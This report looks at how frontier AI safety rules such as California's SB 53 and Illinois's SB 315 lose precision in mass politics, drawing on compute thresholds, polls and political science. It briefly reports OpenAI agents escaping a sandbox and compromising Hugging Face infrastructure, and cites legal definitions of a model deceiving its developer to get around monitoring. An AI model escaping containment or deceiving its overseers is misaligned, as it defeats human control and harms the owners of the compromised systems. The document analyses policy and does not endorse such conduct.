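# Loss of technical precision when frontier AI safety proposals enter mass politics

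## What do technical AI safety proposals contain that a slogan leaves out?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the few companies that train them. Since 2023, governments in Europe and the United States have been writing rules for it, mostly from specialists' designs. In the United States, AI also became a subject of mass politics in 2026, meaning that voters, campaigns, protests and elections help shape the outcome alongside officials, experts and lobbyists. The loudest demands were short: ban it, pause it, stop building data centers, protect children, protect jobs.

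Technical precision may be lost between specialists' drafts and popular demands. A rule is precise to the degree that it states exactly whom it covers, what triggers it, what the covered company must do, how compliance is checked, and what happens after a breach. A slogan has hardly any of this precision and shouldn't be expected to. A law needs it, because courts and agencies can enforce only the operative text, the clauses that create duties and penalties, and not the title, findings or press release.

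### The instruments

Most rules for frontier AI begin with a compute threshold, which is based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that any model above that threshold has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 29, 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher, at 10^26. The statute, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), counts the original training run and also later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, the extra training that adapts a finished model.

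A safety framework is a company's own account of how it finds and manages severe risks. SB 53 requires frontier model developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to write one, publish it and follow it. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability is dangerous, how it protects unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model in-house. The company decides how much to promise on each topic. California State Assembly staff noted in their analysis that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty, so companies that promise more take on more legal risk.

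Evaluation regimes require the developer or outsiders to test models for dangerous capabilities or behavior. Evaluators typically test whether a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, carry out a cyberattack unsupervised, or evade its operator's control. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that the EU requires providers of models above its threshold to run such evaluations. California requires less. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law sets no score that a model must reach, and as written, a company could comply by reporting that no outsiders took part.

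Illinois is the first state to mandate outside audits of large AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, became law on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify the annual audit as its main difference from the California and New York laws. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor with no financial interest in it and may not make the fee depend on the findings. It must give the auditor access to unredacted documents, though it can restrict note taking and require the auditor to read them in its offices. It must also publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor judges whether the company followed the statute and its own framework, so a company with a thin framework could still earn a clean report.

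Incident reporting requires developers to tell a public authority about serious failures within a set time, which is 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The definition of an incident probably matters more than the deadline, though the deadline is what people compare. In California and Illinois, the theft of model weights or a loss of control over a model counts only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Both states also count harm on a catastrophic scale, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

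The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed test environment, and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. On a plain reading, an escape like this that hurts nobody and causes less than a billion dollars in damage is reportable only under the clause on deceiving the developer. Mackenzie Arnold, LawAI's director of US law and policy, said afterwards that voluntary reports had "proven insufficient" and asked for mandatory reporting with the power to investigate.

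### From a slogan to a rule

The two state laws fill in all five parts of a precise rule, whatever one thinks of their ambition.

| Part of the rule | California, SB 53 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Developers of frontier models; most duties fall on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | The same |
| Trigger | A model whose training took more than 10^26 operations, later modifications included | The same |
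| Duty | Publish and follow a framework; publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days | The same, with incident reports within 72 hours and the framework due from 2028 |
| Checking | Summaries of in-house risks to a state office; protection for whistleblowers | The same, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million at first, up to $3 million for each later violation |

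The slogan "pause dangerous AI" doesn't specify who must pause. A drafter has to decide whether it binds only companies, or also universities, government laboratories and people who download and modify an open model. The Illinois definition of a "person" covers only nongovernmental bodies, and both states exclude lawful federal activity from their definitions of catastrophic risk. A pause with the same exclusions would not cover a military program.

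A safety proposal needs a test for which models are dangerous. The test can be a model's size, which a company knows before training starts, or a measured capability, which nobody can establish until the model exists. California and Illinois also had to define which harms count. Their laws cover a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage, and only through a few routes such as weapons assistance, unsupervised cyberattacks or escape from control. New York set the threshold at 100 people. None of these definitions covers a chatbot that harms one child or a model that puts a million people out of work, which would surprise many people who want a pause.

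A call to "pause" AI doesn't specify whether companies must stop training models, releasing them, or using them internally. A company barred only from releasing models could still train a stronger one and use it in-house. A pause on new training runs would leave every existing model in service, and developers might still be able to improve those models unless the rule counts fine-tuning as training. A pause with no end condition is a ban, so someone also has to decide how long it lasts and what evidence would end it.

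A slogan also leaves out how compliance would be checked. A published document can show that a framework exists, but it cannot show that a data center is idle, and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) notes that companies often keep their training compute secret. An enforceable pause would need inspectors, or chips that report their own use. It would also need a different penalty. SB 53's maximum of $1 million is 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest firm in its top tier, and its enforcement clause includes no power to halt a model. Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025) reports that fines under the EU Act as a whole range from 7.5 million euros or 1.5% of turnover to 35 million euros or 7%. Even the largest fine might not deter a company that thinks its next model is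 worth more.

Two people at the same rally can hold opposite answers to every one of these questions, and nobody could tell from the slogan on the placard.

### How rules lose precision

Precision can go missing in several ways, and the remedies differ:

- A blunt rule covers much that is harmless, or misses much that is dangerous, because its category is crude.
- A misdirected rule answers a real public grievance but leaves untouched the risk that its safety advocates cared about.
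- A hollow rule has a strong title and weak, voluntary, delayed or unenforced duties.
- A rule with an outdated number keeps a figure that suited the technology on the day of drafting and no longer does.

Bills can be vague too, not only the slogans of popular movements. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act, New York's frontier AI law, in December 2025, she criticized the bill in her memorandum for imposing broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The final New York law and California's SB 53 are both fairly clear about who must do what, but they are weaker than earlier versions. New York's has no outside audits and smaller fines than the original proposal, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations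 (RAISE Act)*. The version history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) includes a requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030, which legislators struck before passage.

Using an outdated number is the mistake specialists are most likely to make themselves, because they like to use numbers. It is also a problem for a movement, since an official can revise a regulation more easily than a movement can change its slogan. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI politics, used the phrase "summoning spirits it cannot control" in the subtitle of his September 2025 essay *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

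### Training compute as a stand-in

Expert proposals are approximations too, and the compute threshold is a clear example. Regulators care about risk, which depends partly on what a model can do, which in turn depends partly on how much computation went into training it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* therefore concludes that training compute is "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It argues that compute can pick out models that deserve a closer look but should not be a direct input to high-stakes decisions.

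Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this and argue for the modest role. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, treat the number as an initial filter to use alongside other measures, such as capability evaluations and risk estimates. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, mainly value the number because it makes it easy to identify systems of concern in advance, if imperfectly. A company knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy, but it cannot test a model that it has not yet trained. SB 53 applies the same reasoning in its procedure for revising definitions, which requires officials to consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

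One argument against compute thresholds is that a model's capability can increase without a matching increase in training compute, for example through heavy post-training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute of the original run, so a developer can improve a model a good deal while the total barely changes. Counting that compute, as California does, will seldom push a model over the threshold, although a very large reinforcement learning run could.

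A developer can also use distillation, training a small model on the outputs of a large one so that the small model keeps much of the large one's performance. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) describes this as decoupling what a company can deploy from the original training run. California's definition does not mention the compute used to train the larger teacher model, so a strong distilled model could fall below 10^26 operations.

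Inference, the computing done when a model is used, may be the widest gap. A model that reasons for longer on each question, or drafts many answers and keeps the best, performs better with no extra training. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds that all of them attach duties to training compute and none to inference. It still concludes that thresholds are a useful pre-screen at the training stage. But Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

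The two camps agree on most of the facts but differ over how much error is acceptable in a threshold, which depends on what the threshold is for. A few missed models and a few needless reports are acceptable if crossing it only means that a company must publish a report and answer questions. But if the threshold determines what a company may build at all, the same errors ban models that should be allowed and allow models that should be banned. Stronger demands therefore rely more heavily on a number that even its defenders call rough.

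Estimates of the compute used to train actual models are rough. Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks training runs, puts GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2×10^25 operations, twice the EU threshold and a fifth of California's. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26. Epoch warns that this figure comes largely from xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". Where a developer discloses too little, Epoch may infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model from Anthropic, it gives a probable range of 5×10^25 to 2×10^26. California's threshold is in the middle of that range, so an outsider cannot tell whether the model exceeds it.

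Epoch's latest count has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not rule out. The newest entries date from mid-2025, so the count is a minimum. By Epoch AI's estimate, frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so a threshold set at the frontier is about a fifth of the frontier a year later. Given that growth, it is odd that Grok 4 still headed Epoch's summary in September 2026, a year after the RAND question cited the same figure. Undisclosed larger runs are a likelier explanation than a real slowdown, though outsiders could not tell the two apart.

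Projections also suggest that a compute threshold meant for a handful of models would cover many more within a few years. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 across its scenarios. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the research group GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

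The drafters expected that the threshold would need updating, so Article 51 instructs the Commission to amend it "when necessary", but sets no date. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms, while experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported revising it and giving companies a way to rebut the classification. By April 2026, four months before the rules became enforceable, the Commission had still not committed to a change, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

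Replacing the number with a description creates its own problems. The Commission may already designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, regardless of its training compute. But Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that "systemic risk" in the Act is itself a flexible and uncertain legal category, which writes ignorance about these models into law instead of resolving it. A different proposal, LawAI's "automatability trigger", would put a safety rule into effect only once an AI system can do the compliance work cheaply and well. Its sample clause sets numerical limits, including an error rate of no more than 1% and a price of no more than $10,000 per model evaluation. The clause also leaves it to the Secretary of Commerce to determine whether such a system exists, and LawAI acknowledges that a highly deregulatory administration could use that discretion to delay the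 rule well beyond what legislators intended.

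## Does the public prefer bans and pauses to technical rules?

The public mostly does not prefer bans. When pollsters make American voters choose between safety rules and a ban on stronger AI systems, they choose the rules by about three to one. They prefer the ban when the only alternative is no regulation. Large majorities also support testing, outside review and published results, which are plain-language versions of requirements that California and Illinois wrote into law.

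A popular movement would be most likely to oversimplify technical rules if ordinary voters wanted cruder measures than specialists do. The surveys suggest that most voters don't, but surveys are a poor guide to more detailed preferences, because few respondents know much about the subject and approving of a rule in a survey has no consequences for them.

### Rules against a ban

The clearest test is in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The institute, which TIME describes as a nonprofit that advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development, has a stake in the answer. On June 10 and 11, 2026, it surveyed 1,007 likely voters through opt-in online panels and weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. It reports a margin of error of 4.2 points.

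The institute described three approaches to the most advanced AI and had voters choose between two at a time. Under mandatory standards, companies would have to build in safety and security measures, including guardrails that prevent people from making bioweapons with AI and AI from evading human control. With no regulation, only users would be responsible for illegal activity. A ban would prohibit systems more powerful than today's.

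Voters preferred standards to no regulation by 78% to 8%, and to the ban by 66% to 21%. They preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%. So about a fifth of voters want a ban even when they could have standards, and roughly another two-fifths (63% minus 21%) would choose one only if the alternative were no regulation. The institute reads the 63% as a "refusal of the unregulated alternative more than a call for prohibition", which fits its numbers.

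The fallback could still matter a lot. In mid-November 2026, the federal frontier safety proposals listed in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) were all still bills or frameworks. Voters who judge Congress by its record are therefore comparing a ban with very little, and in that comparison they prefer the ban.

The ban in that pairing was only temporary and would end once research proved the stronger systems safe. A permanent ban would probably have received less support.

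The wording also helped the standards option, because the institute described guardrails that, by definition, prevent bioweapons and loss of control. California's SB 53, by contrast, holds a company to a framework the company writes itself. The 66% chose something much stronger than the California or Illinois law. Respondents who doubted that standards can keep a powerful system under control could say so only by picking the ban or "not sure".

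Support for federal oversight varied with the wording of the question, but a majority favored it in all eight questions, with support ranging from 59% to 78%. Respondents preferred required government review to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Support was lowest, at 59%, for federal national-security testing, arguably the most specific of the eight proposals.

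The institute ran a similar experiment on local data centers. When the alternative was data centers with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters chose to ban them. When the alternative came with guardrails, support for an identically worded ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose to allow the data center. These guardrails applied to the AI in the data center. They covered safety and security requirements, transparency, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining, but none would lower electricity bills.

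Electricity costs are a major reason people oppose AI data centers. In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data center in their community. Quinnipiac offered the opponents three possible reasons, and 72% picked electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. Perhaps many opponents have other reasons that Quinnipiac didn't list. Or perhaps the word "guardrails" reassures people regardless of what the rules contain, which would be bad for precision because sponsors of a rule with little substance can use the word too.

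### Support for a pause depends on the alternatives

Other surveys seem to show majorities for stopping AI development. The Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, surveyed 2,000 adults between September 29 and October 5, 2025. In its report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64% wanted an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. The same share thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable.

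In the same survey, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported a pause. At least 37% must therefore have backed both, so they evidently didn't see the two as rivals. Few respondents wanted a permanent ban, at least on the nearer technology of expert-level AI, for which 17% chose "never" and another 40% wanted a halt until it is controllable and safe.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in its September edition, gave respondents four positions on what American AI companies should do. Thirty percent said the companies should "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", and 47% said they should slow down. Quinnipiac's pollsters do not campaign on AI, and they ran the survey after a summer of news about rogue agents, when one might expect support for stopping to be near its highest.

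YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News on September 16–18. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that most people worry about AI models harming people on their own, but "very few think AI should be stopped completely". Respondents wanted the United States to stay ahead of China and expected AI to lead to medical discoveries.

Most people polled want AI development to slow down. In a poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% said AI is developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down, according to a polling memo by Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group that campaigns for regulation.

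The share who would stop depends heavily on what else respondents could pick:

| What respondents could choose | Pollster and date | Share for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% |
| An immediate pause until advanced AI is proven safe, with no rival option | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% |
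| A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| Stop until safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| A ban on systems more powerful than today's, or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |

The questions cover different things, so the gaps between their results are only rough. But three of the rows come from one survey conducted over two days, and they range from 21% to 82%. Campaigners for and against a pause could each quote that survey accurately.

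Nearly all the popular versions also include a condition, such as "until proven safe" or "until their safety can be evaluated", and somebody would have to test whether a system meets it. Most supporters of a pause are therefore, in effect, asking for an evaluation regime as well.

### Approval of testing, review and disclosure

Verasight, a polling company, asked 1,690 adults about specific AI policies on June 18–19, 2026, in a survey it paid for itself. In its report, *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 89% supported requiring AI companies to publish safety-test results for their strongest models. The same share supported independent review before release, and 80% would let the federal government block a system it finds poses a risk.

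Polls find similar support when they mention that safety rules could slow AI development. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and 9% opposed it. Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that is concerned about American competitiveness with China and had no obvious reason to want strong support for rules. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 80% of respondents to that survey wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9% preferred speed with fewer rules.

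These answers go further than the California and New York laws. Legislators in both states left out audits, so they were not following what voters tell pollsters. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, which doesn't campaign on the issue, surveyed 1,330 adult citizens between February 17 and March 20, 2026. *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said too much.

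People agree much less about who should do the testing. Gallup let respondents name more than one tester, and 72% named independent experts, 48% the government and 37% the company itself. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News survey in which 8 in 10 registered voters favored a careful approach, but its headline adds that voters "don't know who should steer".

### Surveys that make people weigh details

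People can answer an approval question in a few seconds, but when some researchers have tried to make them think harder, support for rules has held up fairly well.

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation briefs respondents and gives them the arguments on both sides before asking for a decision. Experts from each side review the material first. For its *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the program surveyed 1,202 adults between July 30 and August 7, 2025, on five proposals under consideration in Congress. Three concerned AI programs that make decisions about people's lives, such as in hiring or health care, and two concerned deepfakes.

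On tests and audits for decision-making AI, 59% to 69% of respondents found the arguments against regulation convincing, including the argument that caution will hurt innovation, while 77% to 84% found the arguments in favor convincing. At the end of the survey, 79% supported a government test before a program goes into use, 78% supported audits of programs already in use, with a duty to fix any problems found, and 74% supported disclosing training information to the government on request. None of these three figures had moved by more than two points since the same questions were asked in 2024.

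This is the best evidence that approval of testing and audits survives a good counterargument, but it concerns programs that screen job applicants or welfare claims. Opinion could differ about a frontier model that might help build a weapon. Respondents also judged each proposal separately and never had to rank them.

The two deepfake proposals show why it matters whether a poll makes people choose between policies. Eighty percent supported prohibiting deepfakes in campaign ads, and 80% supported labeling all publicly shared deepfakes. When Quinnipiac asked a similar question in March 2026 but made people choose, 45% wanted disclosure of AI-generated material in political ads and 38% wanted a ban.

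Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), researchers at the policy research institute RAND, surveyed 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 for *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*. On a ten-point scale for the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems, 48% gave the highest score and 78% gave six or more. The researchers then asked, "who would you trust most to manage and operate them?" Respondents could choose the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, no oversight, or none of the above.

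"None of the above" was the most common answer. More than half of those who chose another option picked one of the two partnerships. Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, and they may be right. It could also mean distrust of everyone on the list, which would fit Quinnipiac's finding in September 2026 that 74% have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The question also combines operating a model with inspecting it, so people who wanted a private firm to do the first and the government to do the second could not give that answer.

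Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 in the United States. In a conjoint experiment, people compare pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, placed either government or technology firms in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Respondents judged proposals for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare.

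Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or about 56% against 44% if both kinds appeared equally often. This effect was roughly four times as large as the effect of who was in charge or at what level. Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest. They also preferred government to company control but showed no clear preference between national and international rules. Even proposals with the less popular features scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale on average.

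People in very different countries prefer safety, and the preference doesn't depend on ideology, which specialists may find encouraging. But a proposal's stated purpose affected people's preferences far more than its mechanisms did, even though the experiment reduced these to two simple features. If that carries over to real bills, voters would support a law with "safety" in its title about as much if its duties were weak as if they were strong. The experiment cannot settle this, because none of its proposals had strong or weak duties. It also didn't include a ban among the options.

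### What approval ratings leave out

People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when a stranger reads it to them. For example, in the AI Policy Institute's most popular item, 86% agreed and 6% disagreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. The institute acknowledges that the question did not specify a mechanism. It lists several possibilities, including controlling access to specialized chips, cutting off customers' access to a model, and cutting the power to a data center. Each has different drawbacks and would apply to different companies, so the 86% result does not show majority support for any particular bill.

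Response options matter as well. In Verasight's survey, the four answers on disclosure (strongly support, support, oppose, strongly oppose) add up to 100%, which leaves nobody undecided. When the same survey allowed people to be unsure, many were:

- 33% did not have enough information to judge the industry's own proposals for regulation.
- 35% were not sure whether the government or the companies should have the final say in a safety dispute.
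- 56% were not familiar enough with the situation to say whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge whether a model is safe.

Some of the 89% who approved of disclosure would surely have been unsure too, if Verasight had let them.

In late March 2026, Quinnipiac found 65% opposed to data centers and 24% in favor. Annenberg, which finished its interviews that same week, offered a neutral position. It found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them, and 30% were neutral. The surveys also differed a little in wording and method, but the neutral option probably explains much of the 16-point gap in opposition.

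Many people say they know little about AI. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 14% of respondents said they knew a great deal about it, 31% a good amount, 34% "just some" and 19% "hardly anything". The evidence suggests, however, that support for strict rules does not rest on ignorance. Half of those who claimed to know a great deal were very concerned about AI, against 31% of those who knew hardly anything. Lundgren and Tallberg found more support for regulation among more knowledgeable people, and the Future of Life Institute reports that such people wanted tighter safeguards. These findings rely largely on how people rate their own knowledge, which may differ from what they actually know.

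For anyone drafting a law, the more serious gap is that none of these results covers how many training operations should trigger a duty, below what revenue a company should be exempt, how quickly a developer must report an incident, or what an auditor may read. Gallup acknowledges that its poll "did not explore which specific AI rules Americans support maintaining". Pollsters have good reason to leave such questions out, since most people would be guessing. As a result, nobody can cite public opinion to settle whether a training threshold should be 10^25 or 10^26 operations.

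Sponsorship is a fairly small concern for the broad finding that the public supports regulation. The AI Policy Institute and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for caution and wrote their own questions, but their headline figures for regulation (78% and 73%) are no higher than those from Gallup, Quinnipiac and Maryland. Sponsors more visibly influence which questions get asked and which of several true numbers goes into the title.

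### What moves people to act

A person can approve of audits and never think about them again. Legislators care about salience, meaning how much attention the public pays to an issue, because voters who don't care about an issue won't punish anyone over it. Most of the surveys above measure salience badly or not at all. Asking whether people "strongly support" a policy is a step toward measuring it, but respondents give up nothing by choosing that answer.

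Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, aimed to learn which messages about AI would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact a representative. The lead authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public mobilized on AI risk. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity). On October 20 and 21, 2025, they showed the messages to 1,063 Americans. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set.

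Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons messages did modestly, and existential risk came last overall. Forcing respondents to choose was a sensible way to avoid the inflated agreement that rating scales produce. The result deserves some extra trust because it differs from the researchers' own experience. They write that early warnings of mortal danger moved them and their colleagues to act.

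But the test had weaknesses. It only scored messages against each other, so a message could win most of its rounds and still get nobody to sign anything, and the researchers didn't check whether anybody did. Each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could pull down the theme's average, as happened with mental health. In the researchers' focus groups, people who worried about their jobs rarely connected the worry to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. The fieldwork also took place nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

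That last point may have changed. By the autumn of 2026, AP-NORC found that about 8 in 10 adults thought it "extremely" or "very" important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). On a rating scale, then, keeping AI under control is now about as popular a goal as protecting workers. Nobody seems to have repeated the forced-choice test since. Quinnipiac came closest in September, when it asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52%) or AI agents acting on their own (33%).

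The policies people approve of therefore overlap only partly with the issues that move them to act. People support independent testing of frontier models, but the message test suggests that they are more likely to write to a representative about a threat to their job or their child. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about these everyday harms will turn into demand for structural measures against larger ones, but they did not test this. Technical precision depends on that step, because a voter angry about chatbots harming teenagers might be satisfied with a law that addresses only that problem.

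The November 2026 midterms gave a firmer measure of opinion, because exit polls surveyed people who had voted. NBC News asked voters about an issue that Crowell & Moring describe as "AI and data centers" and that Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, describe as data centers alone. In that poll, 23% called the issue "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, which together make the widely quoted 56%. The same poll found that 76% would oppose a new data center in their community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports large majorities against local construction in its own exit polls.

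The 56% shows that AI in some form had become a voting issue, which was hardly true a year earlier. In the Seismic Foundation's June 2025 polling of five countries, respondents placed AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. But the exit poll let voters call any number of issues crucial, and Nazzaro and Frazin report that the economy, fuel costs, corruption and the state of democracy ranked higher. Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* cites a Marquette poll in which Wisconsin voters strongly opposed data centers but still ranked them behind the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

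Respondents could answer "crucial" for different reasons, so the figure does not establish a mandate for frontier safety rules or a pause. A voter angry about an electricity bill and a voter afraid of losing control of superhuman AI would both have given that answer. So would a construction worker who wanted the data center built, though there were fewer such respondents.

Data centers also had the practical advantage that people could vote on them. The local measures on the ballot that day ranged from moratoriums to limits on energy use, and most passed. No measure offered voters the option of having the AI systems inside the data centers tested instead.

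## Why would a wider political fight make proposals simpler?

A political fight that involves millions of people has to be about something they can all recognize, and each group that joins brings its own priorities. Political scientists worked out most of this decades before anyone proposed a compute threshold. Some expect public interest to make the resulting law crude or empty, while others think that if the public paid no attention, industry would quietly strip the law of substance anyway.

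### Adding people to a fight

The classic account comes from the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957). He imagined a quarrel between Tom and Dick. If Harry steps in, the quarrel changes, whatever Harry does. Schattschneider used "scope of conflict" to mean how many people, and which ones, a political fight draws in. He thought scope often decides the outcome, because the balance between two sides always changes when their numbers change. The side winning a small fight therefore wants to keep it small, while the losing side wants outside help.

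AI safety advocates have often been on the losing side. Governor Newsom vetoed their main California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and its successor, SB 53, requires less of companies. Some of them then turned to the public, which fits Schattschneider's account.

The argument of Schattschneider's *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960) implies that a wider political fight makes proposals simpler. Its chapter "The Displacement of Conflicts" draws the electorate as a circle and a conflict as a line across it. A serious conflict has to unite the people on each side of the line as well as divide the two sides. But the people on one side want many different things, so they can act together only if they subordinate most of them to one dominant interest. An auditor's right to read unredacted documents is unlikely to be that interest.

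Conflicts also compete with each other, because people change sides when the dispute changes. If the dispute is over outside testing of frontier models, an electrician who worries about rogue AI supports testing. If it shifts to a local data center, she may want the work and oppose her former allies. A homeowner who has never thought about rogue AI joins them against the data center, and AI companies that disagreed about testing are on the same side again.

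Schattschneider thought the greatest danger to a cause came from bigger, irrelevant conflicts that draw the public's attention away, rather than from its declared opponents. He called this "the power of irrelevance". He also observed that one reliable way to suppress an issue is to give it no arena. Opponents of data centers could use zoning boards and local ballots, but supporters of testing had no such arenas.

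This explains misdirected rules fairly well, but the theory is loose. Harry can join either side, so knowing that a fight will grow doesn't tell anyone who will win it. Schattschneider admitted that no one could prove his point of view. He also didn't think small fights were more sober. According to Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, a set of student notes, the most important line in the book is his complaint that in the world of pressure groups "the heavenly chorus sings with a strong upper-class accent".

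Politics also simplifies issues that most voters have never heard of. *The Structure of Policy Conflict* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2006) draws on interviews with 315 advocates and officials about a random sample of 98 federal issues from the last two years of the Clinton administration and the first two of the Bush administration. All 98 issues were complicated, and the professionals who worked on them knew the history and their opponents' arguments thoroughly. These experts saw perhaps ten considerations in an issue, but the political debate typically concerned one or two. In most cases one side wanted change and the other defended the status quo.

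One of the 98 was a dispute over the technical threshold for "high performance" computers, which were subject to export limits. Dell, Intel, Microsoft, IBM and others wanted the government to change how it identified these machines. They pointed out that the computers used to design nuclear weapons are largely custom-made and not exported. They failed because members of the Senate Armed Services Committee did not want to look soft on defense. The technical question was reduced to a slogan without any mass movement. To judge what popular attention does to an AI law, one should therefore compare it with an AI law that passed without much attention, and not only with a specialist's draft.

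### Reassuring the public

The public often stays quiet while business does well under laws meant to restrain it. The usual explanation was apathy, but Murray Edelman's *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960) proposed that people may also go quiet because they are satisfied. Some groups want resources, meaning goods or the freedom to act. Others want a sign that somebody has suppressed a threat to them, and a new statute can give them that sign on the day it passes.

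Edelman gave a chapter of his 1964 book, *The Symbolic Uses of Politics*, the same title. His argument is roughly this:

1. Many unorganized people feel threatened, and legislators pass a law that names the threat.
2. People feel safer and stop watching.
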